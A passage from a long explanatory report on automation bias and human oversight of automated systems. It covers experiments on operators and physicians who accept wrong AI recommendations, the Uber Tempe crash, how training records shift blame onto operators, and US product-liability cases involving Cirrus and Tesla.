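The simulator also gave students quick feedback, which many jobs lack. The alarm stayed red after a wrong repair, so students soon found out that the aid had been wrong. A doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis from an aid may not find out for months, or ever. People can learn from failures only if they discover them, and in medicine a trainer would often have to point them out.

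### Checking without noticing

Warnings and staged failures both aim to make people check more, which helps only if they notice what the check reveals.

Skitka's report gives some reason for optimism about training. She asked 70 students to imagine flying a twin-engine aircraft. The computer recommended shutting down one engine, but the gauges indicated that the other was failing. When she told students how reliable each source was, they generally followed the more reliable one, and on average showed no preference for the computer. Skitka concluded that people in the flying task had followed bad instructions because they hadn't looked at the gauges, not because they had looked and still sided with the aid.

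The Berlin experiments mostly support her. In the study by Bahner and colleagues, students who caught the false diagnosis had checked 89% of the relevant readings during earlier faults, compared with 49% for students who accepted it. But about one in five of those who accepted it had looked at everything they needed to reject it.

To investigate this, Reichenbach and colleagues stopped the simulation as soon as each student had accepted or rejected the last diagnosis, and asked what they had seen. Of the 11 students who accepted it, six hadn't checked everything. The other five had, but four of them seemed not to have properly taken in the readings they opened. These four resembled the operators Bainbridge described, who could write down a number without noticing that it was wrong.

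Drilling operators in checking does not ensure that they will notice errors. A trainer can teach them to open the right screens in the right order, and can confirm from a computer log that they did, but they may still miss what is on the screens. Someone has to plant an error to find out whether the operators would catch it.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, concluded that complacency "cannot be overcome with simple practice" and that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". The review found both problems in experts as well as beginners.

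The experiments support the review's claim that training cannot prevent overreliance on automation, if "prevent" means eliminate. But training still helps. Skitka's briefing cut commission errors by a third, and Manzey's own group found that experience of failures had large effects. According to the review, complacency appears when people have several things to do at once and the other tasks compete with monitoring for their attention. A lesson on complacency doesn't remove those tasks, so an employer might achieve more by taking some of them away than by repeating the lesson.

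### Teaching doctors the limits of AI

Some of the newest evidence comes from studying doctors who use language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All of them had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write instructions for them, and how to evaluate their output critically.

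Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual reference sources. The researchers gave half the physicians recommendations without errors and the other half a set with deliberate errors in three of the six. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted the recommendations, according to a summary by NEJM Clinician.

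Reviewers scored the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. Physicians given error-free recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those given flawed recommendations in three cases averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the flawed recommendations lowered scores only in those three cases, the loss in those cases would be about 28 points.

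Twenty hours of training is far more than most people get before they start using a chatbot at work, and it didn't stop these physicians from relying on one too much. But all of them had taken the course, so the trial can't show how much it helped. Untrained physicians might have lost the same 14 points, which would mean the course made no difference, or they might have lost more, perhaps 30.

The comparison also combines two effects. Flawed recommendations misled some physicians in some cases, but physicians who received them also lacked the correct recommendations that the others had in those same cases. A group working without AI would have separated the two effects. A different simulation, with 223 healthcare professionals, suggests that being misled is part of the problem. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that wrong AI advice in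 that study reduced accuracy significantly below the professionals' baseline.

General knowledge of a system's limits may help less than expected. A physician who knows that language models make plausible mistakes still doesn't know whether the recommendation on the screen is one of them. According to the same review, people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. More specific knowledge, such as that a system often misses one type of growth, would be easier to use because the doctor would know where to look. Makers of a narrow image-reading tool can work out many such weaknesses in advance, but a general chatbot's mistakes are harder to list.

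Some medical writers want trainers to stage AI errors, much as the Berlin researchers did. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends simulations in which the AI gives intentionally wrong advice. It also recommends that clinicians assess the patient themselves before seeing the AI's advice. Both recommendations are reasonable, but they are not results. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot exercise in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on what AI can and can't do, then used a web application with a built-in chatbot. It notes that researchers have done little to evaluate automation bias at this stage of medical training.

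### Adding a cue to the screen

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of whether a change to the display could help doctors who had already had training. Participants needed at least ten hours of structured training on language models, according to the trial's listing on DecenTrialz. The 72 physicians each assessed six cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

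Half of the participants saw only the recommendations. The other half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark test and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating with a red, amber or green traffic light. The researchers produced these ratings by averaging the judgements of three language models from different families.

Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the benefit could be small or quite large. Because everyone in the trial had some training, the result shows that a better display can reduce errors that remain after training. It doesn't show that the display would work as well without training, or that it helped more than the training did.

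The traffic light probably worked better than Skitka's "Verify" prompt because it distinguished between cases. A prompt beside every instruction gives people no reason to check one more carefully than another, and they can't check everything with equal care. A red light shows a busy doctor which recommendation to spend time on.

It could also create a new kind of over-reliance. If the three models behind the rating make the same mistake as ChatGPT, the light will be green when the recommendation is wrong, and the doctor may be less likely to check than before. The physicians may have scored higher because they reasoned more carefully or because they just deferred to the light. Researchers could find out which by running a trial that includes some cases where the light is wrong.

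Training overseers and showing them confidence scores both seem to have inconsistent benefits, according to Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that showing people the AI's reasons doesn't consistently reduce automation bias either, and sometimes makes them trust wrong recommendations more.

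A more thorough redesign changes what the person has to do. Sterz and colleagues describe systems that produce a short list of answers that includes the correct one with at least a chosen probability. The system decides by itself when the list has only one answer, and a person chooses when it has several. For certain tasks, people and machines together made more accurate decisions this way. The person doesn't have to watch a stream of mostly correct answers for the occasional bad one, but cannot catch errors in the cases the system decides alone.

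### Lessons or attention monitoring for drivers

Drivers of partly automated cars seldom have any training in supervising them, but training might not stop them relying too much on the automation. In 2016, Tesla's then president, Jon McNeill, tested the company's Autopilot system and wrote in an email that he had driven past exits because he was "immersed in emails or calls". He added that he knew this was not a recommended use. McNeill presumably knew more about Autopilot's limits than any short course could teach a customer. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) gives his experience as an example of how comfortable people become with a system that seems to work flawlessly.

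Other drivers don't know the automation's limits. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* discusses interviews that Nordhoff and colleagues held with 103 users of Tesla's driving automation. Some had used it in unsafe conditions because they were inexperienced or unsure what it could handle, while others had knowingly broken the rules for using it. Training could help the inexperienced drivers, but those who broke the rules already knew them.

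Attention monitoring can in principle deal with both, because it responds to drivers' behaviour rather than their knowledge. The car checks whether the driver's hands are on the wheel or their eyes are on the road, and sounds an alert if not. It also works on every trip, including trips taken years after a lesson.

But drivers in the interviews said the hands-on-wheel check was easy to get around. Even an honest driver can hold the wheel while thinking about something else, just as the Berlin students opened the right readings without taking them in. Drivers can also ignore alerts. The driver in the first fatal American crash involving Autopilot, in 2016, had been watching a film and had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel.

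Tesla chose stronger monitoring over training in December 2023, when it recalled two million cars after the US road safety regulator investigated hundreds of crashes. The regulator had concluded that Autopilot's design "was not sufficient to maintain drivers' engagement". A software update made the alerts more prominent, added checks when drivers switched on the steering function, and suspended the function for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Drivers received a written summary, which they could skip, but no lessons or test. In April 2024 the regulator opened a new investigation that covered the update. Later that year, Kahn and colleagues judged that it was not yet clear whether the changes worked.

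The recall and the interviews can't show whether lessons or monitoring would do more good, because nobody assigned similar drivers to one or the other. To compare them properly, researchers would give some drivers lessons, some monitoring, some both and some neither, then test them weeks later with a failure that triggers no warning. There is reason to expect monitoring to work better against inattention, and lessons against misunderstandings, such as a driver's belief that the car will stop for a parked lorry.

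### Whether the results apply to professionals

Most of these experiments used students who had practised for a few hours and had nothing at stake. An airline captain or a senior radiologist has years of experience and a career to protect, so it would be reasonable to expect them to do better.

Radiologists also rely too much on automation. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with what the participants believed was a new AI system. Its suggestions were correct for the first ten mammograms, which established its credibility, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

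| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but the most experienced radiologists still got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* also found, in a simulation with 20 radiology residents, that those further along in their training were much better protected, though it warns that the sample was small. Experience doesn't always help. In a study of pilots by Mosier and colleagues, the more experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors, perhaps because years of reliable automation had taught them that they didn't need to check.

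The professionals in these studies were experienced at reading mammograms or flying, but not at catching automation's errors. Nobody had given them repeated practice with failures and told them each time what they had missed, as airlines do for engine failures. The studies are therefore stronger evidence that professionals over-rely on automation than that good training couldn't help them. Even the 20-hour course for physicians in Pakistan was a general introduction to language models. Drilling the doctors in catching wrong diagnoses might have done more.

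The experiments may also make the problem look smaller than it is. Skitka's aid gave a wrong instruction or missed an event in about one case in eight, Dratsch's system was wrong in 12 of 40 mammograms, and the physicians' recommendations were wrong in half the cases. Systems in everyday use are often much more reliable. Frequent errors remind people to check, and an operator whose system fails once a year gets almost no such reminders. Hospitals, however, have safeguards that laboratory experiments leave out, such as next-day test results and colleagues who read the same scan.

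A hospital could test whether its course works by putting some wrong AI recommendations into practice cases several months after the course, and comparing doctors who have taken it with doctors still waiting to. It would need to count problems that both the AI and the doctor missed separately from wrong recommendations that the doctor accepted, since a course can reduce one and leave the other unchanged. It should also count how often doctors reject correct recommendations, because doctors who become suspicious of everything the AI recommends would lose the benefit of using it.

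## How training moves blame from designers to operators

A hospital that trains its doctors to catch AI errors usually keeps a list of who attended. If a doctor later accepts a wrong recommendation and a patient is harmed, the hospital can use the list to show that it told the doctor to check. Even if the training was worthwhile and the doctor was careless, attention shifts to what the doctor did and away from why the hospital bought a system whose errors are so hard to notice.

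Training of this kind makes operators answerable when something goes wrong, and it can shift public blame, moral responsibility or legal liability. Public blame is what people, including journalists and officials, say about whose fault an accident was. Moral responsibility depends on whether the operator deserves that blame. Courts decide legal liability by their own rules. Newspapers can blame a pilot who did nothing wrong, and a company can pay a settlement while the public blames its employee. A training record can shift public blame quite easily, but it shifts moral responsibility only if the operator could actually have prevented the harm.

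### How a training record shifts blame

Blame usually moves in small steps:

1. Engineers find that an automated system sometimes fails in a way they can't easily fix, or managers decide that a fix would cost too much.
2. Managers give the operator the job of catching the failure and write a rule, such as "monitor the display at all times".
3. An instructor teaches the rule, and the operator passes a test or signs a form.
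4. Months later the system fails, and the operator misses it.
5. Investigators and journalists ask whether the operator followed the rule. The operator didn't, and the form proves that they knew about it.

Training turns a question about design (could anyone keep this up for a whole shift?) into one about compliance (did this person do as instructed?). Compliance is much easier to establish. It may take a day to check with a form and a video recording, while experts can take months to find out whether people in general can do the task.

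Training can move blame from designers to operators without anyone intending it. The engineers may want to avoid false alarms, the instructor wants operators to be safe, and the personnel department routinely keeps attendance records. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar shift in AI, where developers leave users to notice risks after a system's release, and calls the result "laundering responsibility for safety to front-line developers or to end-consumers". The paper bases its argument on the history of disasters and does not measure how often this happens.

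The operator's acknowledgement can be a single small action. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes a 2015 proposal by Tesla that drivers should approve each automatic lane change by using the turn signal. This improves safety if the driver checks the mirror first, but a driver who signals out of habit has still approved the manoeuvre without making it any safer.

### The moral crumple zone

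A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, but in a moral crumple zone the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. Elish illustrates the idea with two well-known accidents.

The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 began with a clogged filter, in equipment that had been giving trouble for weeks. The reactor shut down automatically, but a relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level. Operators inferred it from a tank that stayed full, so they concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the core melted. Two weeks later, the Los Angeles Times ran the headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". An Associated Press story about the regulator's findings opened with the operators' mistakes and mentioned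 only at the end that control rooms were often poorly designed.

In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. The angle then became so extreme that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Lowering the nose was the right response, but it restarted the warning each time. The two control sticks weren't linked, so neither pilot could feel what the other was doing. The aircraft hit the sea within about four and a half minutes, killing all 228 people on board. Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but not yet on this aircraft. American news reports led with the pilots' failure to understand what was happening.

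Elish adds that certification can have the same effect. Regulators treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. So if the handover itself causes an accident, the pilot is the only part of the system that can officially have failed.

She accepts that the operators at Three Mile Island made the accident worse, and objects only that public accounts so often looked no further than the operators. Her evidence is a few articles she chose as illustrations, which show that moral crumple zones exist but not how common they are.

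Elish also gives a counterexample from the 1980s, when a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave at least six patients massive overdoses while its display showed that it had delivered no dose. The New York Times attributed the overdoses to a "Computer Mistake". The technicians could not have known about the fault, and by the time the story became public, nearly two years after the first overdose, inquiries had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish expects operators to take the blame mainly when an accident makes news at once, before anyone has examined the machine.

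Training can move blame toward or away from operators, depending on how thorough it is. French investigators listed insufficient training among the causes of the Air France crash, which directs attention to the airline. An operator who has completed a thorough course can no longer claim ignorance.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator in the driver's seat, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The fullest account is the US National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

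| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 | The operator looks down |
| 5.6 | The car's radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The software switches between "other" and "vehicle" several times |
| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle |
| 1.2 | The software recognises that a collision is imminent and suppresses braking for one second |
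| 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | The car sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator turns the wheel |

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not work out that she was crossing. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. They had added the one-second delay to stop the car braking hard for false alarms, and the car did not alert the operator during that second. After the delay, the car still did not brake hard, and it hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Uber had programmed it to brake hard only when that would prevent a collision, not when it would only make one less severe.

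Uber had also removed two safeguards. The Volvo came with collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but Uber had these switch off whenever its own system was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with its safety features on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 and slowed to below 10 mph before hitting her in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result, and its simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but a British test centre that re-enacted the crash on a track also found that the car either stopped in time or slowed considerably.

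The other safeguard was a second operator. Until autumn 2017, one watched the road while the other recorded anything unusual on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person with a tablet, which let it run more cars.

Vasquez had completed Uber's training course, which lasted at least three weeks and included classroom lessons, a written test, a driving test and practice with a mentor. On a closed track, trainees faced motorised dummies that moved out in front of the car like jaywalking pedestrians. After the course, she completed the same test route 73 times with the car driving itself. The NTSB concluded that her knowledge of the system was not a factor in the crash.

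The lessons with dummies partly made up for poor design, since they taught operators to expect jaywalkers, whom Uber's software did not account for. A better design was feasible. By September 2018, Uber had software that, in a simulation of the crash, predicted Herzberg's path and began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

Uber's supervision of operators was much weaker than its training. A camera filmed the operator, but managers seldom watched the recordings unless someone had reported a problem, and investigators found no sign that anyone had ever checked Vasquez's. Uber knew that operators used their phones because it had caught 18 of them doing so between April 2017 and February 2018. It retrained nine and dismissed nine.

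Vasquez's own conduct was poor. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where, according to the NTSB, she had put her phone, which was streaming a television show throughout the trip. Investigators calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start to respond. That would probably have been enough to prevent the crash or make it less severe.

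### Who answered for the crash

The NTSB, which does not assign legal fault, named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight and failure to guard against operator complacency as contributing factors. It also cited Herzberg's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

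Public officials had begun to distinguish Uber's responsibility from its operator's long before that. Elish recounts that within days of the crash, Tempe's police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault but didn't rule out charges against the operator. Video of Vasquez looking down soon appeared on television, and news coverage began to focus on her. The first official account of the software failures came two months after the crash.

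In March 2019, eight months before the final report, a county prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation", in a letter that WAMC (2019) quoted. The law firm Jones Day (2019) noted that the prosecutor gave no further explanation. A neighbouring county had referred the case to the prosecutor because that county had once run a safety campaign with Uber. Uber settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona testing programme, according to Fortune (2019).

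Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020 (Shepardson, Reuters). In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyers said she had been reading a work messaging program on a company phone while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat (Newsday, 2023). Because she pleaded guilty, no trial tested this account. If it was true, Uber would bear more of the responsibility.

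Because Uber had removed the second operator, Vasquez had to record events on the tablet as well as watch the road, and recording them meant looking away from the road. The prosecutor nevertheless told the judge that she "had one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road. She was not using the tablet just before the crash.

Public blame and punishment therefore fell more heavily on the operator than the investigation's findings would suggest. It is much less clear that Uber planned her training with this in mind. A company that wanted proof that operators knew the phone policy would have had them sign it, but Uber only went through it in class and printed it in a booklet. The NTSB criticised Uber for not having employees acknowledge such policies individually, which it saw as a sign of a poor safety culture. A signature can remind operators of a rule, but it can also be used as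 evidence against them.

### When it is fair to hold an operator responsible

Sterz and colleagues argue that people who oversee a system are morally responsible if they have the power to change the outcome, know enough about the situation, and are in control of their own actions. In practice, operators also need time to act and the authority to do so. The three accidents differ on these points:

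| Condition | Three Mile Island operators | Air France pilots | Uber operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | No direct reading of the water level | No reliable airspeed, and a misleading stall warning | Trained to expect jaywalkers, with a clear view |
| Time | Hours | About four minutes | Two to four seconds, if watching |
| Authority | Enough to shut off the pumps, but too little to correct the fault, in Elish's view | Full control of the aircraft | Could take over at any moment |
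| Power to change the outcome | Could have left the pumps running | Could have recovered early in the stall | Could probably have braked in time |

A course can give operators knowledge and may help them act faster, but it can't lengthen the warning, give them permission to stop the process, or fix a broken stop button. An attendance record is therefore evidence that an operator had the knowledge, but little evidence that they had enough time, permission to act, or a working stop button.

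Self-control is the hardest condition to judge. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person's mind would wander. An instructor can tell that person to concentrate, but it is unfair to blame them for failing to do what hardly anyone could. Uber allowed its operators to drive for up to four and a half hours before a compulsory break. In the vigilance research that Bainbridge cited, people's attention to a display failed after about half an hour. A city street is more eventful than those displays, but Uber was probably still expecting too much.

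Vasquez chose to stream a television show, and she could have left the phone in her bag. It would be hard to blame her much if she had only been daydreaming with her eyes on the road. The NTSB described her behaviour both as deliberate distraction and as a typical effect of automation complacency. Both can be true, since dozens of uneventful trips may explain why watching a show felt safe without excusing it.

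Given what the investigation found, it was fair to hold the operator partly responsible. This does not reduce Uber's responsibility, because blaming one party more does not require blaming another less. The managers who removed the second operator and the emergency braking had more time to think than she did, and more power over the result.

### How choice affects the responsibility people feel

Operators also judge themselves. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) studied this with 274 people who each monitored a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations, such as bad weather. Each time, six actions appeared on the screen, and the participant had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. A simulated AI system greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on the group.

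In the tenth situation, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" from 1 to 7.

The researchers compared the groups with a statistic called H, which is larger the more the groups' answers differ. Dividing H by 273, one less than the number of participants, gives the share of the variation in ranked answers that is associated with the number of choices:

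| What participants rated | H | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|
| Their own responsibility | 98.87 | 36% |
| How far they had caused the crash or could have avoided it | 58.58 | 21% |
| How well they understood or could have foreseen the crash | 18.56 | 7% |
| The AI system's responsibility | 11.35 | 4% |

Participants with only one available action felt significantly less responsible than those with two, four or six, who did not differ significantly from one another. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ significantly between groups, so there was no sign that participants who felt less responsible held the developer more responsible instead.

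No available action could have saved the last drone, yet participants with more than one option felt more responsible for losing it than those with only one. Giving operators options may therefore lead them to accept blame for an accident they could not have prevented. But participants with more than one option had also made more mistakes in the first nine situations, and may have felt responsible partly because of those earlier crashes.

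The single-action group also made the best decisions, while the other groups did not differ significantly from one another. Faas and colleagues see a trade-off, because the design that prevented most crashes also left people feeling least responsible. They warn designers against offering fake choices to restore that feeling.

The experiment measured how responsible participants felt, not whom outsiders would blame, and it did not vary their training. Researchers could directly test whether training records shift blame by giving people the same accident report with and without a signed record, and comparing how much they blame the operator and the manufacturer.

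### The case for holding operators accountable

There are good reasons to hold operators to account. Elish herself thinks it reasonable to hold people accountable, because a machine can't answer to society as a person can. Licensing can keep out people who don't meet a standard, and the risk of losing a licence gives everyone else a reason to follow the rules. Licensing can also strengthen an operator's position. A captain with final authority over an aircraft can refuse to take off, even if that disrupts the schedule.

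The excellent safety record of airlines doesn't show how much strict licensing contributes, because airlines also have simulators, accident investigators and steadily improving aircraft. In an experiment by Mosier, Skitka and Heers, making pilots accountable had no significant effect on how well they caught the automation's errors, which is slightly discouraging. In Tempe, Vasquez did not legally need a commercial licence, because the test car was too light to count as a commercial vehicle. A stricter licence might have screened or prepared operators better, but she already knew that she wasn't allowed to use her phone.

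Some operators are negligent, and a company that never disciplined them would put other people at risk. Kroll and colleagues write that one should generally assume operators act in good faith and make the best judgements they can with the information they have. This is a sensible starting point for an investigator because it keeps attention on the system, but it poorly describes someone who, earlier in the same trip, looked down continuously for 26.5 seconds.

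Punishment can also hide problems. Uber encouraged operators to report their own violations, but it could fire them for using a phone while driving. An operator who was struggling to stay attentive had a strong reason to keep quiet, and Uber lost a chance to learn that the job was too monotonous.

If the prospect of blame makes operators more careful, it should make designers and managers more careful too. After the crash, Uber had each operator sign the phone policy separately, which gave it better evidence against anyone who broke the rule. It also brought back the second operator, kept Volvo's emergency braking on, and installed a camera that sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds. These last three changes made it fairer to hold operators to the policy they had signed.

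## What training can and cannot transfer in law

Uber's signed phone policies would help it prove that an operator knew the rule. But when an injured person sues for damages, the court also examines the machine and what its maker told people about it. Training records can help a maker show that it gave proper instructions or that the operator was careless, but they are much less useful for defending a bad design.

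### Three questions about a product

Product liability is the law on when makers and sellers have to pay for harm caused by their products. Each American state has its own version, but many courts draw on the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, a summary of the law by a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. It separates defects in manufacturing, in design, and in instructions or warnings. A manufacturing defect, such as a crack in one aircraft's wing, seldom has anything to do with training. Most disputes about operators come down to three questions:

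1. Was the design defective? Under the Restatement, it was if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk and the product was not reasonably safe without it. Florida courts may also ask whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect.
2. Were the instructions and warnings adequate?
3. Did the user share the fault? If so, a jury can usually divide responsibility by percentages, and the maker may pay less.

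The design question is close to the test for compensatory training, since both ask about a feasible better design.

### Why a warning does not excuse a bad design

Warnings used to protect makers more. Under the previous Restatement (1965), a seller could assume that users would read and obey a warning, and a product that was safe if they did was not defective.

The current Restatement rejects this in section 2, comment l. If a maker can reasonably design a risk out of a product, it must do so rather than leave a significant risk to a warning. Warnings are not "a substitute for the provision of a reasonably safe design". The comment explains that a warning may never reach the user, and that users may be inattentive or not motivated enough to follow it. If no reasonable alternative design exists, adequate warnings are normally enough. The hierarchy of hazard controls, which engineers apply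 before anyone is injured, follows much the same order.

The Texas Supreme Court applied the newer rule in *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998). Roberto Martinez was fitting a 16-inch tyre to a 16.5-inch wheel rim when the tyre exploded. A label on the tyre, with a picture of a worker flying through the air, warned against this mismatch and gave instructions to use a mounting machine and not to lean over the tyre. He followed none of these instructions. But he had just taken a 16-inch tyre off the same rim, so he believed the sizes matched, and his employer had not provided a working mounting machine.

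Martinez argued that Goodrich should have used a stronger bead, the ring of steel wire that holds a tyre to its rim. Goodyear had used a similar bead in some of its tyres since 1977, and Goodrich adopted one in 1991, a year after it made the tyre that injured him. The jury put all the responsibility on Goodrich and awarded $5.5 million in compensation. Goodrich replied that the tyre was safe for anyone who followed the label, which Martinez had not complained about, but the court upheld the finding that the tyre was defective.

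Under the court's ruling, a jury can still weigh warnings alongside the cost and usefulness of the alternative design. Goodrich might have won if nobody had known how to make a better bead.

A good course is usually more effective than a label, but the reasons behind comment l apply to both. In the Restatement's example, a worker loses his balance on the back of a moving garbage truck and catches his foot in the compactor, despite a warning in large red letters. An hour of training on the compactor wouldn't have stopped him from losing his balance either, but a guard might have kept his foot out of the machine.

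### How training enters a case

A maker can cite training as part of its instructions or as evidence that the user knew the danger and was careless, while an injured person can argue that the instructions were incomplete because training was missing.

A claim that a maker's instructions were inadequate is hard to win if the user ignored them. In *GMC v. Saenz on Behalf of Saenz*, a case about a truck that overturned after a tyre blew out, Justice Hecht (1994) considered whether inadequate instructions could be the cause of an injury that the user would have avoided by following them. The Texas Supreme Court reversed the judgment against General Motors. When the court rejected the older rule on warnings four years later, in the Martinez case, it supported its decision by quoting its own remark in *Saenz* that people often fail to follow basic instructions. A user's failure to follow instructions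 can therefore protect a maker from a claim about its instructions but also support a claim about its design.

Claims about instructions are also easy to make after an accident, because someone can always think of one more thing the maker might have said. James Henderson and Aaron Twerski, who led the work on the current Restatement, later suggested a remedy. According to Jotwell, a site where law professors review each other's work, they would extend the requirement of a reasonable alternative from design claims to warning claims. Applied to training, this would require an injured person to identify the missing lesson, which the families in the next case could do precisely.

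### Glorvigen v. Cirrus

In December 2002, Gary Prokop bought a Cirrus SR22, a fast light aircraft with an autopilot. He had flown at least 200 hours in an older Cessna without one. The price included two days of training from the University of North Dakota Aerospace Foundation, which Cirrus had hired to provide it.

Prokop's licence allowed him to fly only when he could see the ground. A pilot who strays into cloud without instrument training can lose all sense of which way is up. In the SR22, the correct response was to switch on the autopilot. Prokop received handbooks explaining the autopilot, diagrams about flying into cloud by accident, and a slide presentation. He was then supposed to practise in the air in Flight Lesson 4a, switching on the autopilot and turning the aircraft around while wearing a hood that blocked his view outside.

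The instructor ticked off most of the exercises on the syllabus but none of those in Lesson 4a. He testified that he had given the lesson but forgotten to record it.

About a month later, before dawn on 18 January 2003, Prokop took off with his friend James Kosak to watch their sons play hockey. An accident investigator testified that Prokop hit turbulence, decided to go home, lost sight of the horizon and became disoriented. Prokop never switched on the autopilot. The aircraft stalled and crashed, killing both men.

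The jury found Cirrus and the training foundation each 37.5% at fault and Prokop 25%. It set damages at $7.4 million for Kosak's family and $12 million for Prokop's. An appeal court overturned the result, and the Minnesota Supreme Court upheld that decision by four votes to two (Product Law Perspective, 2013).

Justice G. Barry Anderson, writing for the majority in *Glorvigen v. Cirrus Design Corporation* (2012), accepted that Cirrus had to warn pilots and give them adequate instructions. Under Minnesota law, a warning must attract attention, explain how the injury could happen, and tell users how to avoid it. Cirrus's written materials did all of this, and nobody claimed they were inaccurate or incomplete. The families could cite no case in which a court had required a manufacturer to train its customers, and the majority refused to create such a duty.

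Cirrus had promised the lesson, but only in its contract with Prokop. The majority thought breaking that promise might be a breach of contract but was not negligence. This left Kosak's family in a particularly weak position, because a contract normally protects only the people who made it.

Justice Paul Anderson dissented and would have let the jury decide whether written instructions were adequate for such a fast and complex aircraft. Cirrus and its supporters had warned that coffee pot makers would have to train their customers too. Anderson called the comparison absurd because a maker's care should match the danger of its product. He also argued that a company can owe a duty of care in addition to its duties under a contract. Otherwise, he reasoned, an injured taxi passenger could sue the driver only for breach of contract.

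The dissent fits the evidence on skill better. The foundation's own director of training testified that this lesson works only "up in the sky with the pilot". Minnesota's test for a warning concerns the information a maker has supplied, but a pilot can have all the information about a manoeuvre and still be unable to perform it while disoriented. However, the majority's rule is easier to apply, because a court can read a handbook much more easily than it can judge how much practice a customer needed.

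Each rule also gives makers an awkward incentive. A maker with good handbooks faces no negligence claim under the majority's rule if it skips a promised flight lesson. The dissent's rule could expose a maker that offers training to a risk that a competitor offering less would avoid. *Cirrus Decision*, an article on the earlier appeal ruling from the aviation website AVweb, describes this as a "damned-if-you-do, damned-if-you-don't" dilemma.

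The court never decided whether the missing lesson caused the crash. Prokop had chosen to take off in poor conditions, and one practice turn might not have saved him. But the unticked boxes affected the jury's view of who was at fault. Training records that a company keeps to prove what an operator learned can also be used against it, because they show what it failed to teach.

### Benavides v. Tesla

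On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot along Card Sound Road, a mostly unlit two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida. Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph there, but he pressed the accelerator and reached 62 mph. Then he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran through a T-junction and struck a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it.

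In the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025), Judge Beth Bloom set out the facts and decided what a jury should hear. The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it did not sound an alert about them or brake. According to its manual, the steering function was only for highways and limited-access roads, but Tesla let drivers turn it on elsewhere.

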